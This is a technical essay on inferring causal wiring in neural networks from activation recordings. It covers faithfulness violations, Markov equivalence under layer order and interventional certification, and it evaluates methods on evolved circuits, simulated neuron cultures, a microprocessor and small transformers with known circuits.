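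Inferring the graph from the data requires the converse assumption, called faithfulness, that every independence in the data comes from a missing connection in the graph. This assumption can fail. The PC algorithm also requires causal sufficiency, which means that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded ones. Most of the theory for linear systems also requires each variable to have its own noise source. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) observe in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that this excludes any variable that is an exact function of the others.

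In a trained network, every unit is such a function, since all the variation in the recordings comes from the choice of prompts. Yang and colleagues relax the noise assumption for linear systems, but they still require each variable to draw on at least one independent source that a given direct cause lacks. The natural candidates for sources in a transformer are the tokens. A neuron in layer 5 at the last position normally depends on every token in the prompt already, so a neuron in layer 6 at that position has no further token to draw on. (Tokens aren't independent of each other either, since they come from the same text.)

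Later activations also determine earlier ones. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models map different prompts to different activations, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. A full set of hidden activations therefore identifies the prompt, and with it every other activation in the network. If a researcher holds such a set fixed, no other activation can vary, so every conditional dependence is zero whether or not a connection exists.

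A single deterministic link can mislead the PC algorithm. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X→Y→Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Given X, Y has no variation left, so it looks independent of Z and the algorithm deletes the edge between them. The algorithm also correctly deletes the edge between X and Z, which are independent given Y, and this leaves Z with no connections.

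Treating several units as one block sometimes reveals edges that are missed when the units are tested separately. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example in which one component of a vector determines another. The PC algorithm finds no edge from either component to the target, but it finds the edge when it tests the whole vector at once. This approach suits attention heads because their outputs are vectors, but the result no longer shows which part of the vector matters.

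Recording only a few units restores some noise to the data, because everything unrecorded acts as noise. However, an unrecorded unit usually feeds many recorded ones, which makes it a hidden common cause. Recording more units leaves fewer of these confounders but brings the data closer to determinism. Some algorithms, such as FCI, allow for hidden common causes, but their graphs leave more undecided. Linear methods also avoid full determinism, because they subtract only linear predictions and leave a nonlinear remainder. The remainders of different units are not independent noise, though, because they come from the same text.

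The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations require a coincidence. In a linear model with coefficients drawn at random from continuous distributions, the probability of an exact violation is zero. Training does not draw weights at random, though, and near-violations already cause trouble in finite samples. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) explains that the PC algorithm's guarantee for Gaussian data needs the partial correlations between connected units to stay above roughly

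$$\lambda \simeq \sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

for p variables and n samples, whatever the algorithm holds fixed. With 4,096 units and 10,000 samples, that is about 0.029. For this to hold in large systems, the number of variables may have to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size, and the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations, exclusive-or connections and cancelling paths as ways faithfulness can fail. Small examples of each show what a researcher could do about that kind of failure.

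### Copies

Suppose units a and b have the same activation, 0 or 1, on every recorded input, and a later unit computes c = max(0, a). The recordings fit c = a, c = b and c = (a + b)/2 equally well. We can distinguish the three by setting a to 0 and keeping b at 1 on an input where both units are normally 1. Then c is 0 if it depends only on a, 1 if it depends only on b, and 0.5 if it depends on their average.

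More recordings of the same kind don't help. Conditioning makes the problem worse, because holding either unit fixed also fixes the other, so the PC algorithm deletes both edges. A sparse regression doesn't favor either unit, since its penalty on the sum of absolute weights is the same for every weighted average wa + (1−w)b with w between 0 and 1.

A new condition helps if a and b come apart in it. If they agree only because two cues always occur together in the recorded text, other text may separate them. If they agree because they have identical incoming weights, no input ever will, and only an intervention can. (When a, b and c are neurons in adjacent layers, one can simply read the weights into c, but not when they are SAE features several layers apart.)

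*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) makes the same point about deterministic variables in general. The parents of a deterministic variable can replace it in any conditional distribution, so only interventions can identify its role. The paper's method, ENCO, combines recordings with interventions. It made no errors on a graph of three binary variables in which the second copies the first and both influence the third. On ten random graphs where every variable with an effect on others was deterministic, ENCO made 1.4 errors per graph on average. SDI, an older method that also uses interventions, made 20.6, so interventional data alone is not enough to recover the graph accurately.

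Noise on every unit does not always remove the problem. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example in which A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3. A third variable, X, is about 10 when B is above 0.5 and about 0 when B is below −0.5. B always has the same sign as A, so either one is enough to predict X. The data therefore fit both A→B→X and B←A→X.

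Layer order would not distinguish between those graphs if A, B and X sat in successive layers. Setting B to −1.5 while A is positive would distinguish them, because X would drop to about 0 if B drives it and stay near 10 if A does. Inputs that put A between −1 and 1 would also work, because B would then sometimes differ from A in sign. In a trained network, units that are almost always either clearly on or clearly off could produce the same ambiguity.

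### Exclusive-or

ARACNE misses exclusive-or relationships. If a and b are independent fair bits and c is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, then each input shares 0 bits of information with c, but the two together share 1 bit with it.

The scores for single units stay at zero even with more data. Holding b fixed reveals the connection between a and c, because a then provides a full bit of information about c. But many methods never run this test. The PC algorithm deletes the edge between a and c in its first round of tests, and the causation-entropy search stops immediately because no single unit has a positive score. Testing pairs of sources would detect the connection, but 4,096 candidate sources make 8.4 million pairs for each target.

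Sun and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, noting that it requires exactly even odds. If a and b are each 1 with probability 0.6, a and c share 0.028 bits, which is small but detectable with a few thousand samples. If a and b are each 1 only a tenth of the time, as a sparse feature might be, a and c share 0.21 bits. So a new condition that makes the inputs less balanced would reveal the connection. Exact balance is probably rare in language models, although exclusive-or logic occurs in artificially evolved networks.

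The choice of units matters too. A single ReLU neuron can't compute exclusive-or from a and b, but two can if their outputs are added, with h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a) and c = h₁ + h₂. Each hidden neuron's correlation with a, b and c is about 0.58 in absolute value, so a researcher who records the hidden neurons can see both steps of the computation. The problem returns if the researcher leaves them out, or if a unit multiplies two signals, as gated neurons do.

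Intervening on a flips c on every input, upwards when b is 0 and downwards when b is 1. The average change is therefore zero, so a researcher who averages signed effects over many prompts would miss the connection even with unlimited interventions.

### Cancellation

Let a and ε be independent with variance 1, and let b = a + ε and c = a − b. Then c = −ε, which is uncorrelated with a even though a feeds c directly with a weight of 1, because the path through b has a weight of −1 and cancels the direct connection.

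More data would not change the zero correlation between a and c. Their partial correlation given b is exactly 1, but the PC algorithm deletes the edge between them before it conditions on b. Together with layer order, the algorithm returns a→b→c, which contradicts the data. The correlation is 0.71 between a and b and −0.71 between b and c, so a linear chain would give a and c a correlation of −0.5, but their correlation in the recordings is 0.

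Such a mismatch can serve as a warning. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) recommends reporting mismatches between a graph and the test results behind it, but also shows that a wrong graph can agree perfectly with those results. In one example, the total effect of one variable on another was only 0.04, and the algorithm judged them independent in most simulations even with 10,000 samples.

Ordinary patching also fails here, because raising a by 1 raises b by 1 and their effects on c cancel. Detecting the direct connection requires raising a while holding b at its recorded value, as path patching does. A new condition would help only if the two routes no longer cancelled under it. For example, if b were a ReLU neuron that stayed at 0 throughout some condition, c would equal a there and their correlation would be 1.

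### A common cause

Suppose a unit x feeds two later units, a = x + u and b = x + v, where x, u and v are independent with variance 1. The correlation between a and b is 0.5 even though neither feeds the other, and more data only makes the estimate of that correlation more precise. If a and b are in different layers, a method that infers connections from correlations can report a false edge between them.

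Holding x fixed brings the correlation between a and b to 0 if the researcher has recorded x accurately, but SAE features reconstruct a model's activations only approximately. Suppose the recorded version of x contains an independent error with variance 0.25, so that x accounts for 80% of its variance. The partial correlation between a and b is then 0.17, far above the significance threshold in a large sample, so conditioning on the recorded version weakens the false edge but doesn't remove it.

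Researchers who can choose their inputs can also use only prompts on which x is constant. Any dependence that remains between a and b must then have another source. If they don't know what x is, it is simpler to intervene by setting a to a new value and checking whether b changes. Two units that vary together in the recordings but don't respond to changes in each other have a common cause, and ENCO's test for hidden confounders relies on this pattern. The test isn't guaranteed to work when one of the two units also influences the other.

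### Silence

Suppose h = max(0, a − 5) and c = b + 10h, and a never exceeds 3 in the recordings. Then h is always 0 in the recordings. Its correlation with any other unit is undefined because its variance is zero, and its mutual information with c is 0 bits. Conditioning on other units can't help, since h still doesn't vary.

Whether more data helps depends on why h stays at 0. If one input in a million pushes a above 5, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing such an input, and a much larger sample will probably contain several. If the recorded kind of text never pushes a above 5, only a different condition or an intervention can reveal the path. Setting h to 1 raises c by 10. Ablating h by setting it to 0 changes nothing, since h is already 0, so a survey based on ablation would also miss the path.

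| Case | More data of the same kind | Holding more units fixed | New condition | Decisive intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | no | no, deletes both edges | if a and b come apart | set a, leave b |
| Exclusive-or | no | yes, if the method tests pairs | if inputs become unbalanced | flip a, compare input by input |
| Cancellation | no | yes, if the method tests a and c given b | if it upsets the balance | change a, hold b |
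| Common cause | no | yes, with an accurate record of x | if x is constant | set a, watch b |
| Silence | if h fires on rare inputs | no | if it activates h | raise h above 0 |

### Markov equivalence and what layer order leaves open

Even if all the assumptions held and the sample were infinite, causal discovery could leave some directions undetermined, because different graphs can imply the same independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unconnected variables both pointing into a third.

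The number of graphs in a class depends on their structure. According to *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025), the largest class on n variables contains all n! graphs in which every pair is connected, or 3,628,800 graphs for ten variables. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) puts the average size below four when every graph is equally likely. But for sparse random graphs, the expected size grows roughly exponentially as the density of edges falls, so halving the density roughly squares the size.

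Knowing which variables come first shrinks these classes. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) studies variables that fall into ordered tiers, such as the successive waves of a health survey, where later tiers cannot influence earlier ones. The order fixes the direction of every edge between tiers, which can then determine the direction of some edges within a tier. In the paper's example of seven edges and three tiers, the independences alone determine two directions, and adding the order determines six, leaving one edge within a tier undetermined.

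Layers are tiers of this kind, and units in the same layer have no edges between them, so knowing the layer order narrows even the class of n! graphs to one. Markov equivalence, the standard limit on causal discovery, therefore hardly matters in a feedforward network.

Faithfulness violations and hidden causes remain the larger problems. In the copies case, the rival graphs connect different pairs of units but all respect layer order, so knowing that order doesn't rule any of them out. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) extends the tiered approach to systems with hidden common causes, but an edge between two tiers may then represent such a cause. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* also proves that the average equivalence class is at least exponentially large when graphs can include hidden common causes.

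### Certifying agreement through interventions

If recordings can't identify one correct model, a researcher might still want to know when the remaining candidates agree about everything that matters. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They prove a lower bound on error for any method that uses only recordings, and propose a procedure for choosing interventions.

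Because a and b are copies, the recordings include the value of c only when both are 0 or both are 1. If c can be any yes-or-no function of a and b, four functions fit: a, b, "a and b", and "a or b". Two interventions make a and b differ, and the functions c = a and c = b disagree on both. Any guess is therefore wrong on at least half of these interventions for one of the two functions. In general, the worst-case expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. More recordings do not lower this bound if they never include the combinations that separate the models.

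Their procedure, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), keeps a set of all candidate models that fit the recordings:

1. Find the cheapest intervention on which two candidates disagree, where cost measures how far the intervention departs from the observed state.
2. Apply it to the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
3. Repeat until no intervention below a chosen cost separates any of the remaining candidates.

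If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate agrees with it on all permitted interventions below that cost. In the copies case, two interventions are enough to identify one of the four functions.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on image classifiers. Each image had three handwritten digits. One digit indicated either the left or the right digit, and the correct label depended on whether the indicated digit was at least 5. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. On images where one digit had been edited, they disagreed with the shape rule 26% of the time, because they had learned the colour rule. Giving one digit in ten a random colour during training reduced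 this error to 3%, which adding more images of the original kind could not do.

In a later audit of 18 networks built so that each digit's information passed through a single unit, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of images, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate. On the other images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

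Three of the 18 networks had a second route that bypassed the pointer unit, and no candidate model allowed for this. When interventions on that unit were included, 97% of runs with the larger of two intervention budgets produced a false certificate. ISS tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and here all the candidates made the same wrong prediction. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. Researchers run the same risk if they use recordings to shortlist possible circuits and then intervene only to choose between them.

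ISS is far from working on a language model. It requires advance knowledge of which units can feed into which others, the computation it needs can grow exponentially, and researchers would first have to match a concept spread over many neurons to a variable in the candidate models.

### An identifiability result for concepts in language models

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about recordings alone. They treat the activation vector at token t as a linear mixture of hidden concepts, and model each concept as

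$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j} B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_{j} M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}$$

B contains the influence of concepts at earlier tokens, M contains the influence of other concepts at the same token, and ε is independent noise. Under certain conditions, the recordings provably determine the concepts, up to their order and scale, and the graph that connects them.

The conditions are hard to reconcile with a transformer:

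- **Independent noise.** Each concept needs its own noise at every token. But once the earlier text is known, only one new token arrives at each position, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens provides at most 15.6 bits. That can't supply independent continuous noise to the 3,072 concepts in their main experiment.
- **A smooth, positive density.** Every combination of concept values must be possible. A model has only finitely many prompts of a given length, and each produces one exact set of activations. A smooth density can therefore only be an approximation.
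- **Sufficient variability.** The effect of each earlier concept on the density must vary in a precise sense across more than 12,000 distinct values when there are 3,072 concepts. This would be very difficult to check.
- **Sparse and distinct connections.** No concept may have a neighbour that is also connected to all its other neighbours, and two connected concepts at the same token must not have identical causes at earlier tokens. Closely related concepts, such as a month and a full date, might well break both rules.
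- **Linearity.** B and M are constant, whereas attention shares change with the input. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the model is nonlinear and defend linearity as a workable approximation. Nonlinear methods fail at this scale, with one running out of memory above 200 dimensions.

All the concepts come from one layer, so within a single pass they depend on each other only through shared causes in earlier layers and the text. An edge in this graph is therefore not an effective connection inside the network, except possibly across tokens while the model generates text.

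The experiments support the algorithm more than the assumptions. On synthetic data generated from the same equation, the method recovered both kinds of connection, and the recovered concepts still had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones at up to 1,024 dimensions. Song and colleagues then measured how many standard deviations the expected connection stood out from the others in text with known patterns. For legal text, the figure was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the method linked "appeals" to a later "affirmed", as expected from American court rulings. That link could appear in the activations because "affirmed" follows "appeals" in the text, even if the model never used one word to predict the other.

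## Tests on systems whose wiring is known

In principle, exclusive-or connections, copies and common causes can all make inference from recordings fail. To find out how often it fails in practice, researchers have tested it on systems whose connections they already knew. Most report the true positive rate, which is the share of real connections that a method finds, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unconnected pairs that it wrongly connects. Even when the false positive rate is low, false connections can outnumber real ones, because most pairs in a typical network are unconnected.

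### Sixteen neurons and a few logic gates

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, evolved small networks in simulation to perform two tasks. Each network had 16 neurons that were either on or off, connected by logic gates that read two neurons and write to one. In the first task, the network used input from two sensors at two moments to detect whether something had moved one way, the other way, or not at all. In the second, it used the delay between two ears to identify which of five directions a sound came from. Out of 100 evolutionary runs per task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 produced a perfect sound locator.

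The networks could evolve any of the 16 possible two-input gates. To see which gates a network needed, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed them one at a time and remeasured performance. The average motion detector had 7.9 gates, of which 5.2 were essential, and the average sound locator had 9.1, of which 7.1 were essential. Their averages imply that exclusive-or and its negation made up about 0.7 of the essential gates in a motion detector (14%) and about 1.6 in a sound locator (22%). A random draw from the 14 gates whose output can vary would give 14%, so evolution did not select against these two gates, which hide a connection from pairwise scores.

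Several gates can write to the same neuron, and one can make another irrelevant, so listing the gates was not enough to construct the true graph. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tabulated each network's behaviour over all 65,536 possible states. They counted a connection from one neuron to another only if the second neuron's next state depended on the first. The resulting graph is a map of effective connections, in the terms used here.

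They then recorded each network on every possible input, computed the transfer entropy between all pairs of neurons, and drew an edge wherever it was above zero. In the motion detectors, this found 69.8% of the real connections, with a false positive rate of 6.4%. Per network, that is about 13 real connections found, about 6 missed and 15 false ones added. In the sound locators, it found 80.9% of the real connections, with a false positive rate of 15.0%, or about 21 found, 5 missed and 34 false ones added per network.

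Some of the invented connections ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influences it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that periodic signals can produce these reversed connections. They attribute the missed connections to exclusive-or gates and to gates that hide part of their inputs' influence. For example, each input of an AND gate scores 0.31 bits, although the output carries 0.81. But the sound locators had more exclusive-or gates and a smaller share of missed connections, so the gates can't fully explain the misses. Exclusive-or hides a connection completely only when its inputs are balanced, which may have been rarer in the sound task. Some missed connections may also have had no effect during the task, since the true graph covers all 65,536 states and a network performing its task need not visit them all.

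The missed connections had scores of zero, so no threshold could have recovered them. The conditions were close to ideal. The neurons had no noise, the recordings included every neuron and every input, and each state depended only on the one before.

### Neuron cultures and the trouble with bursts

Neurons grown in a dish connect to each other and begin to fire on their own. Most of the time they fire rarely and independently, but every few seconds nearly all of them fire together in a burst. In *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues (2012) simulated such cultures to test whether transfer entropy could recover their wiring. Each culture had 100 neurons, all excitatory, meaning they make their targets more likely to fire. Each neuron had a 12% chance of connecting to any other. The simulated recordings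 lasted an hour and imitated real ones, in which a camera films a dye that glows when a neuron fires. The camera is slower than the neurons, and light from each cell leaks into the image of its neighbours.

Stetter and colleagues sorted the moments of one recording into seven ranges by the average brightness of the whole culture, and reconstructed the network separately from each. They measured accuracy as the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate, so random guessing would score 10%. Accuracy was about 70% for the dimmest range, around 45% for the next three, and no better than guessing for the brightest two, in which the culture was in full burst.

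The dimmest range also contained about a hundred times as many data points as the brightest. When Stetter and colleagues gave every range the same amount of data, the dimmest did little better than chance, because noise hid the rare spikes. The range just above it then did best. The quiet periods were therefore useful both because they gave cleaner evidence about direct connections and because they supplied much more data.

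During a burst, the culture is so excitable that one neuron can set off many others to which it has no direct connection, so correlations reflect which groups of neurons fire together. Between bursts, a neuron that fires has usually responded to one of its direct inputs. Stetter and colleagues therefore discarded every moment when the average brightness exceeded a threshold. They also included influence within a single camera frame when computing transfer entropy, because a signal can pass between neurons in less time than a frame lasts. Without these two changes, the method did worse than random guessing. With both, it found up to 75% of the connections in one family of networks and typically 60% in another, again at 10% false positives.

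Which periods were analysed sometimes mattered more than which score was used. Plain mutual information could outperform transfer entropy at the best brightness threshold, but its accuracy dropped quickly at other thresholds. Simple correlation also did well on some networks until the simulation included stray light, which made neighbouring neurons look correlated. Half an hour of recording gave nearly the same accuracy as an hour, but with six minutes accuracy fell to about 30%.

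In *Transfer Entropy reconstruction and labeling of neuronal connections from simulated calcium imaging* (2013), Orlandi, Stetter and colleagues added inhibitory neurons, which make their targets less likely to fire. Their method found about 80% of all connections at a false positive rate of 10%. When they used each neuron's known type to separate excitatory from inhibitory connections, it found 80% of the excitatory ones and 60% of the inhibitory ones.

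Inhibitory connections are harder to detect than excitatory ones because they show up only as a drop in how often two neurons fire together. Between bursts, each simulated neuron fired about once every ten seconds. Orlandi and colleagues calculate that two unconnected neurons would fire within the same 60 milliseconds only about six times in an hour. An excitatory connection noticeably raises that count, but an inhibitory one can lower it by only about six. The expected number of coincidences grows with the square of the firing rate, so a weak stimulus that made all the neurons fire more often improved the reconstruction considerably. Too much stimulation made it worse again by disturbing the network's own dynamics.

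Sparse features in a language model would have the same problem. Two independent features that are each active at one token in a thousand coincide about once in a million tokens, so six chance coincidences would take about six million tokens. A researcher can run that many tokens through a model, but a sample large enough to reveal that one feature promotes another may be far too small to reveal suppression.

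### Strong correlations and the wrong model

Transfer entropy makes few assumptions about how a neuron responds to its inputs. Other methods fit an explicit model of the network and read the connections from the fitted weights. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fitted such a model to spikes from 1,000 simulated neurons and, under ideal conditions, misclassified less than 1% of the possible connections.

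*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) identifies conditions under which this approach fails. Even with unlimited data from every cell, sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between highly correlated neurons that are not connected. The error occurs when the fitted model differs from the true dynamics, as it always will for a real brain. It is worst in strongly recurrent networks, where neurons excite each other in loops and become highly correlated.

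An example with three units shows that the same error can arise without a loop. Let a take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let

$$b = \max(0,a) + \varepsilon, \qquad c = \max(0,a)$$

where ε is independent noise with variance 1/18. The only connections are from a to b and from a to c. Now fit c as a linear function of a and b. With unlimited data, and leaving out a constant, the best fit is

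$$c \approx 0.25\,a + 0.5\,b$$

The false connection from b is twice as strong as the real one from a. A linear function of a cannot reproduce the bend in c at zero, but b has the same bend, so including b improves the fit. More data would not remove the false connection. A model that includes max(0, a) as a predictor would give b a weight of zero, and so would a linear model fitted only to inputs where a is 0 or 1, because there is no bend between those values.

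The false weight depends on the correlation between the units as well as the shape of the model. At the noise level above, a and b have a correlation of 0.77. Raising the variance of ε to 0.5 lowers the correlation to 0.48 and the false weight to 0.1. The model still lacks the bend, but b is now a poor substitute for it.

Das and Fiete suggest reducing the bias by using a simple suppressive signal to push the network's activity far from equilibrium, the state it normally settles into. They say that simple correlations from enough of this non-equilibrium data could estimate the connections much better than sophisticated algorithms applied to equilibrium data (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2020). An earlier version of their paper, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also proposes injecting strong noise. Both remedies require intervening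 on the network, but not on one unit at a time.

Unrecorded neurons cause a similar bias. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that this bias grows with coupling strength, and that favouring sparse connections can reduce it. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) adds extra nodes to represent the missing neurons, and learns the connections together with a neural network that predicts future spikes. On simulated ring networks, of the kind that might track which way an animal is facing, this method eliminated false connections better than standard methods did. Its results on recordings from mice agree with theoretical predictions, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a known wiring diagram.

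### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its 3,510 transistors up to the parts that fetch instructions and add numbers. Jonas and Kording simulated the state of every transistor and treated the start-up of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a separate behaviour.

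In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording computed conditional Granger causality between five regions of a simulated chip as it ran video games. They averaged the switching of transistors within each region, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The method correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the result of a calculation, and that the decoders, which interpret instructions, influence the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it also found communication between two parts of the decoder, although the two parts decode independently. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

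Jonas and Kording compared these graphs with the known design by eye and reported no error rates, so the test provides little evidence about how accurate Granger causality is in general. It also doesn't show what the method would have found among individual transistors.

Recordings of single transistors were also misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as if they represented brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting it. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch together. Keeping only the pairs with correlations above a threshold would have discarded most of this dependence.

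The interventions were also hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording forced the transistors on one at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest, a little under half, made no difference. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and their game-specific effects would probably not carry over to other games. A researcher who did not know the chip might still conclude that some of them were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

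The measurements were correct, since the game did fail to start when that transistor wasn't working normally. But it would be a mistake to infer the transistor's function from a single outcome measured in three programs. Altering one transistor at a time also doesn't show what several do together. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain, which has noisier and more varied components and far more inputs to each one.

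Researchers can control the computation more easily in a language model because they write the prompts. By changing one word in a prompt, they can change the part of the computation they want to study while keeping most of it the same.

### When the better fit is the worse model

Without a wiring diagram, researchers can test whether an inferred network reproduces activity that was not used to fit it, but a wrong network could pass because very different networks can behave alike. Stetter and colleagues built three cultures with the same number of connections but different amounts of clustering, and adjusted the strength of the connections until all three burst at similar rates and intervals. Orlandi and colleagues found that a simulation with their inferred wiring had the same firing and bursting rates as the original, but they caution that a wrong network could also match those rates.

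Neuroscientists in Lausanne and Vienna have tested how wrong a model's connections can be when the model fits the recordings well. They begin with two brain areas, A and B, that are always either both active or both silent. In one possible circuit, A receives an input on half of all trials and always activates B, which sends nothing back. In another, each area independently receives its own input on about 29% of trials and always activates the other. Since 1 − 0.71² is about 0.5, both areas are active on half the trials in either circuit, so even unlimited recordings of this on-or-off activity could not tell the circuits apart. Silencing B does distinguish them, because A then stays active on half the trials in the first circuit but on only about 29% in the second.

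They then built two larger versions, each with 500 spiking neurons, one with feedback from B to A and one without. They fitted two kinds of recurrent network to 1,000 trials from each circuit. The first was a standard design in which any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The second included three facts about the brain: neurons communicate in spikes, each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, and inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. It also had a penalty that favoured sparse connections between areas.

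The standard network matched activity on new trials from the undisturbed circuits better than the constrained network did. But silencing B made A active on every trial in the standard network, whereas in the real circuits it left the share of trials with activity in A unchanged in one and lowered it by 3 percentage points in the other. Across silencing and stimulation of B in both circuits, the standard network's predictions of the change were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network.

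Most of the improvement came from two of the constraints, the fixed sign of each neuron's connections and the short range of inhibition. This is probably because the researchers silenced an area by stimulating its inhibitory neurons. A network with the wrong sign or reach for those neurons' connections will also mispredict the immediate effect of the stimulation. Spiking and sparsity made little difference to these predictions.

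The researchers also fitted both kinds of network to real recordings of 1,500 neurons from six brain areas in mice trained to lick when something touched a whisker. They then predicted how often the mice would lick when a laser silenced one of the areas. The standard network again fitted the undisturbed recordings better but predicted the effects of silencing worse. The constrained network's predictions were still wrong by 16 percentage points on average, and they underestimated the effect of silencing for three of the six areas.

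The study tested predictions about whole areas, and the researchers say their method would not be suitable for recovering individual connections. The result is still a warning for anyone who infers connections in a language model by predicting later activations from earlier ones. They would naturally report accuracy on held-out prompts of the same kind, and in this study that kind of score was higher for the wrong model.

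### Applying the results to trained networks

The most important difference between these systems and a language model is the number of possible connections. The table lists the error rates from the evolved circuits and the cultures, with a last column calculated from the other figures. The hypothetical bottom row applies the accuracy that Orlandi and colleagues achieved on cultures to two layers of 4,096 features, assuming that one pair in a thousand has a real connection.

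| System | Share of pairs really connected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of drawn edges that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved motion detectors, 16 neurons | 7% | 69.8% | 6.4% | 46% |
| Evolved sound locators, 16 neurons | 10% | 80.9% | 15.0% | 38% |
| Excitatory cultures, 100 neurons, best family | 12% | 75% | 10% | 51% |
| Mixed cultures, 100 neurons | 12% | 80% | 10% | 52% |
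| Two layers of 4,096 features (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |

In the hypothetical case, the method would find about 13,400 real connections and falsely report nearly 1.7 million. For half the reported edges to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.08% without any loss of true positives. The map could still save some work by cutting the number of edges to patch from 16.8 million to 1.7 million while losing only a fifth of the real ones. A stricter threshold would shorten the list further but miss more real edges.

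The second difference is that a trained network lacks the random activity of the simulated cultures, and this is not purely an advantage. That activity made neurons fire independently between bursts, and those spikes were the best evidence of direct connections. The evolved circuits were also deterministic, and Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded every unit, but transfer entropy still produced more false connections than true ones.

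A single pass has no loops, which is a clearer advantage. This rules out the backward edges that appeared in the evolved circuits and removes one major cause of the strong correlations that Das and Fiete studied. But common causes can still make units highly correlated, so a linear method applied to ReLU neurons could make the mistake in the three-unit example even if all its edges pointed forwards.

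## Sparse regression against patching on transformers with known circuits

Nobody knows the full circuits of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't use one to check whether a method finds the right circuits. They can instead test the method on small transformers trained to carry out a circuit chosen in advance. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) used such models to compare CircuitLasso, which only reads activations, with two methods that approximate patching. CircuitLasso was nearly as accurate as the better of the two and took a third of the time. But all three methods missed at least half of the real connections in most of the models, and a real language model would be a harder test.

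### CircuitLasso

The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. CircuitLasso applies it to every unit in turn:

1. Run the model once on each prompt and store the activations.
2. Average each unit's activation over the tokens of the prompt, so that each prompt supplies one number per unit.
3. Predict each unit from all the units that the model computes before it.
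4. Draw an edge from every predictor that keeps a nonzero coefficient.

If H is the table of activations, with a row for each unit and a column for each prompt, the method solves

$$\hat A = \arg\min_A \lVert H - A^\top H\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A\rVert_1$$

The first term is the sum of all squared prediction errors. $A_{ij}$ is the weight of unit i in the prediction of unit j, and the method fixes it at zero unless i comes before j in the computation. Layer order therefore determines the direction of every edge.

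On the chain a→b→c with correlations of 0.8, the method removes the false edge from a to c. With the error averaged over samples and λ = 0.2, unit c gets a weight of exactly 0 from a. The penalty also reduces the weight of the real edge b→c from 0.8 to 0.7.

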